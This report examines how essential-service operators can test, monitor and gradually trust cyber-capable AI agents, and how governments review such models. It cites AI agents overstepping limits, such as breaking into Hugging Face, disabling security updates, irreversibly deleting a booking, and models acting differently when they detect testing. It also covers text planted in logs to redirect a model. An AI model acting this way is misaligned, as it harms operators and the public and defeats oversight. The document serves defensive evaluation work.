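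The six-agency guidance on agents, from ASD's ACSC and its partners, came out on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). It sorts the risks into five groups:

- Privilege: the agent has more access than its task needs.
- Design and configuration: for example, the system checks the agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour: the agent reaches its goal in a way nobody intended, such as turning off security updates to avoid restarting a server.
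- Structure: one agent's mistake spreads to other agents that trust its output.
- Accountability: nobody can work out which agent or decision caused the result.

These risks lie behind the advice mentioned earlier, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Australia's own advice is more encouraging. On 24 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate's guide for security leaders, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), still described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to give an agent more autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

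### Is cyber defence a low-risk task?

The six agencies' advice, read strictly, rules out most automated response. The agencies are cautious because methods for evaluating AI agents are immature. Until these methods improve, they want organisations to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly.

The argument for using agents anyway is that they can respond faster than people. Infobae cites Palo Alto Networks figures showing that the fastest AI-assisted attacks take 25 minutes to get from first access to stolen data, while an average company takes days to detect an intrusion. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and the fastest attacks aren't typical. But even a much slower attack could succeed before a busy team reached the alert about it.

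The documents disagree less than they appear to about what an agent may do. The six agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and gradual increases in autonomy, which would have little purpose if agents only ever did low-risk tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts autonomous actions if they are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. The risk therefore depends more on what the agent is permitted to change than on the subject of its task. An agent doing cyber defence changes nothing if it only ranks alerts, but seemingly routine tidying of firewall rules can cut off a control room.

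The documents conflict on what information an agent may access. An alert from a substation is sensitive by almost any standard, so an agent limited to non-sensitive tasks could not read it. The Australian guide says that many defensive uses involve sensitive operational information and calls for controls on it. In one of its scenarios, a team that tests an organisation's defences gives a model "relatively broad permissions" to analyse the organisation's architecture, user identities and vulnerabilities. Yet the six agencies, including the directorate's own cyber centre, warn against ever giving an agent broad access. The permissions in the scenario may be read-only, but the guide doesn't make that clear.

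In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) restated the strict rule for individuals. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not undo the removal. In the same notice, the directorate pointed out that defenders can use AI for analysis and prioritisation.

A utility that uses a model for defence can therefore follow all three sources on actions, but it has to depart from the strictest one on data. It should record that decision at the start, and who accepted the risk.

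### Choosing the task and the placement

CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established tool meets the need before pursuing AI. For repetitive work, ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest the even simpler option of cutting back or dropping the parts that have little value.

For example, a hypothetical utility's security tools raise 300 alerts a day. Its two analysts each work eight hours and take 10 minutes to check an alert, so together they can check 96. The utility first tries ordinary software that merges duplicates and closes alerts from known harmless jobs, such as the nightly backup. This removes 100 alerts a day. Checking the other 200 would still take 33 hours, which would require three more analysts a day. The utility decides to try using a model to choose which alerts to check first instead.

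The task has to be specific enough that the operator can tell whether the model failed. "Improve our security" is too vague. A utility could instead give the model five minutes to label each alert "check now", "check today" or "probably harmless" and briefly explain why.

CISA and its partners give an example of such a definition for a fictional company that wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator. The system has to give 30 days' warning, cut downtime by 25%, cut maintenance costs by 15%, and use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth to collect data. The example is weaker on false alarms, which it only requires to be "rare". Without a numerical limit, people who have grown fond of the system can easily excuse too many false alarms.

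The utility then chooses to run the model at the business level of the network, where the agencies expect to find language models, using data exported from OT. The model will advise security staff and have no permission to change anything.

### Harmful outcomes and acceptance thresholds

For each harmful outcome, the utility writes down what would limit the damage and what test result would rule the model out.

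| Harmful outcome | What limits the damage | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A real attack lands in "probably harmless" | Staff check a random sample of that group | It misplaces any of 300 staged attack alerts |
| Too many alerts look urgent | Staff return to the ordinary queue | More than 80 a day land in the first two groups |
| Text planted in a log changes the answer | The model can't change anything | Planted text makes more than 3 of 300 alerts look less urgent |
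| Answers come late | Alerts skip the model after five minutes | More than 1% take longer than that |
| Network secrets leave the utility | Software removes them first | Any password or real device name gets through |
| Staff trust the model too much | Staff decide on some alerts before seeing its answer | Staff accept more than 2 of 20 deliberately wrong answers |

The numbers depend on the utility's own circumstances. If 80 alerts need checking, the analysts have time for 16 more, which they can draw at random from the 120 in the "probably harmless" group. If one of those 120 is an attack, the sample has only a 13% chance of including it. The sample can check the model's general accuracy, but it can't replace the staged attacks.

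Requiring zero successful attacks would be unrealistic for planted text. In the public competition described earlier, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. A model with that rate would have about a four in five chance of failing a test that allowed no successes in 300 attempts. The utility therefore accepts a few successes and relies on the model's lack of permissions to limit the damage.

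The test in the last row covers the staff as much as the model. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to ask vendors how they prevent automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. It also suggests asking how the system signals low confidence and what happens when it fails. The answers help an operator decide what to test, but the directorate warns that vendors' claims and demonstrations aren't enough to show that a tool will work in a real environment.

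### One-way data transfer

The model has to read alerts from the OT network, and a connection that lets data out could also let an intruder in. CISA and its partners recommend that the OT network push data out through a one-way link to a staging area that logs all data passing through it.

At the utility, software on the OT network copies each alert, and the few readings needed to understand it, to a staging server outside that network. Software on that server removes passwords and replaces device names. The model then reads the result through its own read-only account. The logs record its activity under an identity that no person or other program uses, and the model can't write to them.

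A data diode is the safer way to make the link one-way because its hardware can carry data in one direction only. A firewall rule could also do this, but a cyber-capable model might find a flaw in the firewall.

This arrangement has drawbacks. The model can't request more detail from a substation, so an analyst has to fetch it. The sending side gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so a broken link can be mistaken for a period with no alerts. The utility therefore sends a test message every minute and raises an alarm when the messages stop. A diode also doesn't protect confidentiality, because the alert still travels from the staging server to a model on someone else's computers.

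### Testing on a copy

CISA and its partners advise operators to begin on infrastructure built for testing. Early trials in simple simulations are quick and can expose basic faults, such as a model misreading the format of a relay's messages. Later tests should use more realistic systems, including real hardware, and the model should move to the live system only after it performs well enough in those tests. The agencies also warn operators not to expose live data in the test environment, and even a copy of last month's alerts contains the same sensitive information as the originals.

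Test conditions should be as messy as real ones. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing with noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity. A utility could, for example, delete a tenth of the log entries or give the model an out-of-date equipment list.

A small utility may not be able to afford a realistic copy. In April 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which its cybersecurity office launched with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for utilities and their suppliers. Users upload a model and attack it. According to Edwards (2026), the platform measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely, expose sensitive data or perform worse when something fails. The department promises "apples-to-apples comparisons between models", as quoted by FedScoop.

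A utility can't upload Mythos or Astra, because their developers don't release the parameters. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced a testbed in July. Its extension, Stormbreaker, is a closer match, and evaluates large language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. To test a restricted model there, the laboratory would presumably need the developer's permission to connect to it. NLR, another US national laboratory, has a cyber range where teams can attack AI models in an isolated imitation of an energy system.

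A utility can also build a copy of its own system for testing. POWER advises utilities to try out AI on a digital twin, a working model of the system with no physical connection to the grid. The utility's copy can include details that a shared testbed lacks, such as monitoring software that an engineer installed the night before and recorded somewhere the agent can't read.

### What a clean test proves

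Suppose the utility later considers an agent that takes 200 actions a day, and the agent takes no unsafe action in 300 independent trials. If its true rate of unsafe actions is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the probability would be below 5%, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the rate.

The true rate of unsafe actions may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. At 200 actions a day, a 1% rate would mean two unsafe actions a day on average.

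| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound per action | Unsafe actions still possible at 200 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five days |
| 219,000 | 0.0014% | 1 a year |

Hardly any operator could write 219,000 different trials, so testing alone can't show that an agent will go a year without an unsafe action. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the action. Mistakenly logging out two people a day is a nuisance, but disconnecting two devices a day from a control network could put the electricity supply at risk. One unsafe action in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the rate of unsafe actions to about 1.6%, or three a day.

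The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the utility replays 30 attacks ten times each, it has 300 results but perhaps little more information than 30 trials would give. In the worst case, the repeats add no information and the bound is 9.5%.

Test results are even weaker evidence about rare conditions. Among the utility's 1,400 alerts a week, perhaps one comes from a real attack. If the utility tested its triage model on 300 alerts drawn at random, there would be an 81% chance that none came from an attack, in which case a model that called everything harmless would pass. The table of thresholds therefore specifies 300 staged attack alerts. Catching all 300 would put an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate, or roughly one miss every two years at one real attack alert a week.

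Staged attacks include only what the staff who wrote them could imagine. Operators also need separate trials for unusual conditions, such as a storm that knocks out hundreds of devices and raises 5,000 alerts in an hour, or a night when the control centre moves to its backup site. Trials from ordinary days reveal very little about how the model would perform in either case.

A test result also applies only to the version of the model tested, with the same instructions, tools and safeguards. When Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, an operator's tests from June no longer described the system it was using. The utility should keep its trials and rerun them after every change, including changes to its own instructions. It should also hold some trials back when staff adjust those instructions. If they keep adjusting until the model passes the same 300 trials, passing them no longer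 shows how it would handle new alerts.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that models may also behave differently during testing. A model might act more carefully because its surroundings look like an evaluation, or less carefully, as Anthropic's newer models may have done when they took harmful actions after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The 95% bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, and no formula corrects for a difference. The agencies recommend varying the timing and circumstances of tests. At the utility, this includes giving staged devices ordinary names, because a server name like "test-07" would reveal the test.

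The agencies consider it "nearly impossible" at present to validate an agent's security reliably. They point out that current tests only partly match real use and that small changes in wording can alter the results. An operator therefore needs limits on the agent's permissions that would hold even if the test results were wrong.

### Running the model beside staff

For four weeks, the model sorts the utility's live alerts while the analysts work as before. They see the model's answer only after making their own decision, so it can't influence them. A third person reviews the disagreements, because the analysts may be wrong.

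The four weeks produce 5,600 answers, which are good evidence of the model's speed and of how many alerts it marks as urgent, but poor evidence of how many attacks it misses. If real attack alerts arrive once a week, the model would see only four, and even if it got all four right, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 53%. The utility therefore adds five staged attack alerts a day to the live stream. This tests whether the model can find attacks in the conditions it will work in, and makes it less likely to detect that it is being tested. The supervisor keeps a list of the staged alerts so that nobody sends a crew to a substation because of one.

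The utility also has to find out whether the model helps. It can compare how soon the analysts would have reached each attack using the model's order and using the order set by the ordinary rules. If there is little difference, the utility should stop, even if the model has met every threshold, because it would be taking on the risks for little benefit.

### Widening authority in stages

ASD's ACSC and its partners call the next step graduated autonomy. The operator gives the agent more independence as the evidence improves and takes it back after failures.

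| What the model may do | Before it may do more | It loses this authority if |
|---|---|---|
| Sort alerts beside staff | Four weeks within every threshold | It fails any threshold |
| Set the order in which staff see alerts | Three months without missing a staged attack | A staged attack lands in "probably harmless" |
| Close three agreed types of alert, which staff can reopen for 30 days | Six months, and 3,000 clean trials | An alert it closed turns out to be real |
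| Log an office user out for 15 minutes | No further authority planned | It attempts anything else |

If the model closes 50 alerts a day, it could still close one wrongly every 20 days, even after 3,000 trials without an error. The utility accepts this only because staff can reopen the alert. Letting the model log users out deserves a completely new assessment, with a new list of harmful outcomes, because the model would then be an agent that changes live systems. The model does not control OT anywhere in the table. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a person is involved in the decision.

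Before the first test, the utility sets the conditions for stopping, because people find it hard to stop a system that mostly works. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced strange scanning on their network to the company's agents and let the run continue. At the utility, the analyst on shift can switch the model off without asking anyone. When the model's version changes, it goes back to sorting alerts beside staff until it passes the tests again.

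### The failsafe and the rehearsal

The utility's failsafe sends alerts to the ordinary queue, in the order set by the old rules, whenever the model doesn't answer within five minutes or gives an answer the software can't read. This is the safe state because people still see every alert. Closing unsorted alerts instead would reduce the analysts' work but would hide any attack among them.

CISA and its partners also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when an AI's performance drops. A model that has become worse may still answer promptly and in the right format, so checking only for those things could miss the decline. The utility therefore keeps adding five staged attacks a day for as long as it uses the model, and returns to the old queue if the model labels one "probably harmless". If an update made the model miss 20% of attacks, this check would have a 67%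 chance of catching the problem on the first day and a 96% chance within three days.

Staff test the failsafe by deliberately causing failures. They cut the connection, delay the answers and feed the software nonsensical input. They also run these tests at night, when only one analyst may be on duty.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing how cyber defence continues when AI tools fail, are compromised or produce unreliable results. The utility does this by switching the model off for a whole shift once a month, without warning. The ordinary queue has to be running within 15 minutes, and the two analysts have to find at least eight of ten staged attacks. They can check only 96 of the 200 alerts, so they depend on the old rules to put the serious ones near the top. If they find nine attacks in March and six in September, either the rules are out of date or the analysts are losing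 practice. The utility should then fix the problem before giving the model more authority.

### Published results

No utility, hospital group or network company appears to have published an assessment like this of a restricted model. Duke Energy and other US power companies are testing the models, but Infobae reports no results. New York has audited utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. That audit reviewed AI use in general and did not test a specific model. Many energy companies are at an early stage with AI of any kind. POWER cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives at utilities, oil and gas firms and renewables companies, in which 42% were still exploring AI or beginning to implement it.

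Operators have good reason to keep some results private, since a list of the attacks a model missed would help the next attacker. They could safely publish the number and type of trials, the model version and the conditions for stopping. A rural utility with two analysts could then adapt another company's thresholds instead of inventing its own.

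## What do governments check before access widens?

The United States, the UK, the EU and India don't appear to require operators to get such a test plan approved before connecting a restricted model. Their governments pay more attention to the model itself. A review before release can measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws, and how often it refuses harmful requests. A review of how one operator uses the model would cover what it is allowed to read and change, which equipment it can reach, and who checks its actions.

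The two reviews can lead to opposite conclusions. A model that can break into hardened networks may do no harm at a utility that lets it read only copies of code, while a much weaker model could cut off a region's phones if a telecom company gave it control of the core routers.

| | The model before release | Its use inside an operator |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The National Security Agency and other agencies, if the developer volunteers | FERC and NERC for the high-voltage grid, with narrower rules for hospitals and telecoms |
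| UK | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | Sector regulators such as Ofcom and Ofgem |
| EU | The developer itself, with investigation by the European Commission if needed | National authorities under NIS2, plus the AI Act for some safety components from December 2027 |
| India | No authority has to | The national cyber response team and sector bodies |

The rules in the last column, except the AI Act, cover an operator's cybersecurity in general. An auditor could use them to ask about an agent's permissions, but doesn't have to.

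### How the US order works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2 covers operators, and section 3 covers the review of models.

The review applies to any "covered frontier model", which the order does not define. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA must develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

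A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. They may well include operators, because one purpose of early access is to strengthen critical infrastructure. The government's access would then come before a utility gets the model, and the utility may get it long before the public does. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the programme as sharing models before their public release, without distinguishing that from their release to trusted partners.

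The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order does not require any test of whether the model is reliable or stays within its instructions. A model with modest hacking skills would not be covered, even if its judgement were poor.

Agencies can share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers may learn little about how the government evaluates their models and will have limited ability to challenge a designation. The order does not mention giving the results to operators, so a hospital could receive a model as a trusted partner without learning what the NSA had found.

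### Is the review required?

The text of the order does not require developers to submit their models, though accounts of it differ on this point. Under Section 3, the framework is voluntary, and nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), the version Trump signed was narrower than one he had been due to sign in May. CBS News reported that he had postponed the earlier version because he thought it might get in the way of the US lead over China.

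However, that passage limits only what section 3 authorises and doesn't stop the government from using other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the review is voluntary "in name only". It cites GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank is a determined critic of Trump, and its claim that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic's treatment is an inference. But OpenAI confirmed the government's request. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had also questioned whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates".

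A developer can therefore decline the review without breaking the order, but it can't be sure the government will then leave its model alone.

### What the government has done since June

The order set deadlines of 30 or 60 days for most of its tasks. By early December the government had completed some of them publicly and others in secret.

| Task | Deadline | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Directives from CISA on defending federal systems | 2 July | Issued on 10 June |
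| Clearinghouse for vulnerabilities | 2 July | Launched in July |
| Easier access to security tools for operators | 2 July | Some pilots, but no published programme for covered models |
| Classified benchmarking | 1 August | No public results |
| Voluntary framework for developers | 1 August | Final version in early August, unpublished |

Nearly everything known about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended meetings about it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't explain how to judge those capabilities or risks. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release, which makes the tests more relevant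 to the finished product but leaves less time to fix any problems.

A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the White House had not let attendees photograph the final document, so companies were relying partly on memory. The framework also had no process for public reports of incidents that happen before a model's release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There seems to be no public list of the models that have been reviewed.

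The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle. It takes in reports of flaws that AI has found, removes duplicates, checks which flaws are real and tells suppliers and operators which to fix first. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that taking part is voluntary and that operators must still report actual intrusions through the usual channels.

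Gold Eagle could help with judging severity, the weakest part of the models' work. If three utilities scan the same control software and report the same flaw, one team can check it instead of three. The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, but didn't say how many. Cybersecurity Dive noted that most of the limited public information about Gold Eagle came from the order.

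Sharing also carries risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that collecting model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. The law that protects companies from liability when they share such information was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Wiley advised companies to consult lawyers about other protections if the law lapsed.

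CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies on 10 June to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. CyberScoop reported that agencies have three days to repair a flaw that meets all four of the directive's criteria, and that they had until 7 December to start meeting the time limits. The directive doesn't bind private operators, and a power station that has to wait months for an outage to install fixes couldn't comply with it.

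### Help for rural hospitals and local utilities

Section 2 of the order says CISA should help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order provides no new money for this, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded services or the clearinghouse.

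The clearest case of federal help for hospitals is Project Lifeline 250, a free six-month pilot in South Carolina that began on 26 October. According to MeriTalk's *ONCD Launches 6-Month Rural Hospital Cyber Pilot in South Carolina*, it will strengthen hospital networks, provide backup technology for use after an attack, and identify high-risk devices in critical care. The companies named are Cisco, Cyera, Microsoft, Trellix and Zscaler. Geller (2026), in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, suggested the lessons could help protect healthcare nationwide. DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*, traced the approach to an earlier project for water systems.

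None of these accounts mentions a restricted model. The backup technology may be more useful to a small hospital than a model, because it helps keep care going whatever caused the failure.

OpenAI has offered local utilities more than the government has, through its $1 billion in Daybreak credits. Help Net Security reported that the programme had users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by early September. Congress may increase CISA's budget. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency, $77 million more than the year before.

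### Company promises and open models

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to technical controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results (PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*).

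One control is meant to stop models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways, which happened at Hugging Face. It was not yet due in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Even after those dates, an auditor at OpenAI would examine OpenAI's controls, and a utility would have no right to read the findings.

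Some uses fall outside both kinds of review. The White House framework excludes open models, according to Axios. If a local electricity company runs an open-weight model on its own machines and lets it control neighbourhood breakers, the federal review doesn't cover the model, and neither the CIP standards nor state guidance is likely to cover its use. An open-weight model is probably less capable than Mythos or Astra, but it could open the wrong breaker without much hacking skill.

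### The UK

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, not a regulator, so it can examine only what developers agree to show it. In practice, developers have given it a lot of access. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test their strongest models with the misuse safeguards switched off, and it tested Astra before release.

The institute can't force a developer to hand over a model, and it can't block a release, so a developer that disliked its results could release the model anyway or decline to provide the next one. It influences developers by telling them what it has found and publishing some of its results, as it did after GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated company network.

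Other authorities oversee operators. Ofcom oversees the security of telecoms networks, while Ofgem and the energy ministry do the same for electricity under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The health ministry is responsible for hospitals in England. These authorities can demand information and order improvements, but the regulations don't require an operator to get approval before it gives an agent new permissions.

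The institute's tests and the regulators' inspections could support each other. If the institute found that a model could get through a particular type of firewall, Ofgem could ask utilities whether they rely on that type to contain an agent. No law requires either body to do this.

### The EU

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these systems that gives an authority specific legal powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

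The developer can release a model without permission, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The Commission can then demand documents and, if these are not enough or there are signs of a systemic risk, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model and, unlike the UK's institute, can order the model to be withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is likely to act after a model's release.

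The Act probably covers a restricted release as well. It applies to supplying a model for use in the EU as part of a business, whether or not the customer pays, and doesn't exempt models that only a few organisations can use. The Commission has much less influence over a developer that doesn't offer its model to anyone in the EU.

The Act also regulates some uses of AI. Its high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure, including telecoms networks. This category does not cover hospitals, but AI that triages emergency patients is high-risk under a separate category. EU legislators have postponed the duties for systems on the list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

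From then on, the provider of such a component must manage its risks, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The operator must assign trained staff, monitor how it works and keep the logs for at least six months. For critical infrastructure, the provider normally certifies its own compliance, so no authority inspects the system before use. A utility that turned a general-purpose model into a safety component could become the provider and take on all the provider's duties.

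These duties probably won't apply to most uses of restricted cyber models. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components of critical infrastructure. A recital guides how courts read a law but isn't binding. Because of the word "solely", an agent that both isolates suspicious devices and helps balance the load on power lines would not qualify.

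The power company's agent in the earlier example only looked for intruders, so the exclusion would probably cover it, even though the agent left the control room unable to see 40 substations. The exclusion makes sense for a malware scanner that raises an alarm, but much less sense for an agent that can disconnect equipment.

NIS2, the directive on operators' cybersecurity, already covers larger electricity companies and hospitals as well as telecoms networks. Operators must manage supplier risk, report incidents, control access to their systems, plan for continuity and check whether their security measures work. Their senior managers must approve and oversee those measures, and can be held liable if the operator breaks the rules. National authorities can inspect the most important operators without waiting for an incident.

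Of the rules in the four jurisdictions, NIS2 comes closest to a review of how operators in all three sectors use these models. Under it, an inspector could ask a utility which systems its agent can change, who approved that access, and what happens if the developer withdraws the model. But NIS2 doesn't require an inspection when an operator adopts a model or widens its permissions, and inspectors would need to know enough about agents to ask these questions.

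### India

India illustrates the options left to a country whose operators depend on AI models from abroad. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised platforms to get explicit permission from the government before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to people in India. The ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later after industry objected. Its governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

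India also has an AI Safety Institute, which works through universities and other research partners. It has no power to make Anthropic or OpenAI hand over an unreleased model. Under the US order, an American developer and the US government can choose the trusted partners together, and Axios found it unclear whether foreign governments would qualify. The June export controls applied to every foreign country, so an Indian operator could lose access to a model because of a decision that neither it nor its government took part in.

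India has more control over operators. In 2022 its national cyber response team, CERT-In, directed organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours and keep system logs in India for 180 days. A power company using a model hosted abroad would therefore need its own record of what the agent did, rather than relying on the developer's. Telecoms companies can connect new equipment only if it comes from sources the government has designated as trusted. That rule was meant for equipment such as routers and radio masts, and it is unclear whether it covers a model that controls a router from another country.

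### What a review before release can't show

A government could test a model thoroughly and still know little about how it would behave at a particular hospital. In Anthropic's tests, break-ins to real systems were very rare overall, but when the company recreated the circumstances of one break-in, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in most attempts. A government that saw only the overall rate would have badly underestimated the risk in those circumstances.

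A model's permissions change the risk even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a government test finds one unsafe action in every 10,000, and the rate is the same wherever the model is used. A utility that gets 20 pieces of advice a day from the model would receive a bad one about every 500 days, and staff who check each piece could reject it. If another utility lets the model act as an agent and make 2,000 changes a day without approval, an unsafe change would go through every five days on average.

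Much of the trouble in earlier examples also came from details particular to one operator, such as new monitoring software that was documented where the agent couldn't read about it, or a test server with the same name as a live one. A national laboratory can't include these details in its review because it doesn't know about them. The system may also change after the review, as Fable 5 did.

A review before release is still useful because what a model can do in testing carries over to real use better than how it behaves. If a model can exploit a flaw in a common firewall in the laboratory, it can probably do so in any hospital with the same flawed firewall. A small hospital could not discover this by itself, so it would need to be told the result, but the US order keeps the benchmarking classified.

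Reviewing every use in the same depth would be impractical. Suppose 200 operators each use a model in three ways, and the developer changes the model four times a year. Reviewing every use after every change would mean 2,400 reviews a year. At five working days each, they would take 12,000 days, or the work of about 55 people. If an agent could change live systems in only one use in 20, reviewing just those uses would take 600 days, or the work of about three people.

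### Should the review be binding?

One argument for making the US review compulsory is that developers might refuse a voluntary one. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

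Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced with Representative Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its initial release and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

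A binding law could also restrain the government, which can now influence a release without publishing its criteria. The Center for American Progress wants the president to be able to restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its work (Nolan (2026)).

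The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations, because these centres don't depend on developers for money. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, which would let a rural utility see whether it could qualify. A separate proposal in August would make AI itself a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). That could help protect models and data centres from attack, but would not by itself require anyone to examine how a hospital uses a model.

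The main argument against a binding review is that defenders would have to wait for new models while attackers kept attacking. Gottheimer's bill could delay a model by 60 days. If a developer had a major new version ready every 90 days, the newest one available to defenders would be 60 to 150 days old, instead of 0 to 90.

The harm from that delay depends on what defenders already have. The hypothetical utility in the earlier example finds 40 exposed and serious flaws a month. If it had no model, a 60-day wait would leave about 80 flaws undiscovered for up to two months longer. If it had an older model that found 90% of the same flaws, the wait would affect only about eight. The delay would do more harm if attackers already had a model as good as the one under review, and less if the review kept such a model from them.

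The bill also limits the delay by allowing deployment if the government misses its deadline. This protects defenders from a slow agency, but an agency with too few qualified testers could let a dangerous model through by running out of time. The voluntary process has also caused delay. OpenAI waited at least 12 days for approval to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, and no published rule governed the wait.

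None of these US proposals would show how a model behaves with an operator's permissions. A binding review of how operators use a model could be much narrower and delay fewer defenders. A utility could scan code or ask a model for advice straight away, and would need a regulator's approval only before letting an agent change systems that the service depends on. Bank supervisors offer a partial precedent. PYMNTS reported that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. An energy or health regulator could ask operators to show what their agents can change, who can stop those agents and what takes over when they fail.

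## Does narrow access make essential services safer?

Restricting a cyber-capable model makes essential services safer if attackers have to wait for a comparable tool and operators use that time to repair their systems. The dispute is largely about how long attackers have to wait and which operators get to use that time.

### The argument for a head start

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. It warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse, and that attacks could then become much more frequent and less predictable. It argued that defenders who got Mythos Preview first could find and fix flaws before that happened.

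Anthropic didn't release the model to everyone because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards that could stop attackers without also stopping defenders. But it also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, so even by Anthropic's own reasoning, narrow access was a temporary measure.

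Restriction may also make a model harder to copy. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling US models on an industrial scale by training their own models on the US models' answers. A model that only 200 organisations can query gives copiers fewer answers to learn from. Nobody appears to have measured how much difference this makes.

### The reply

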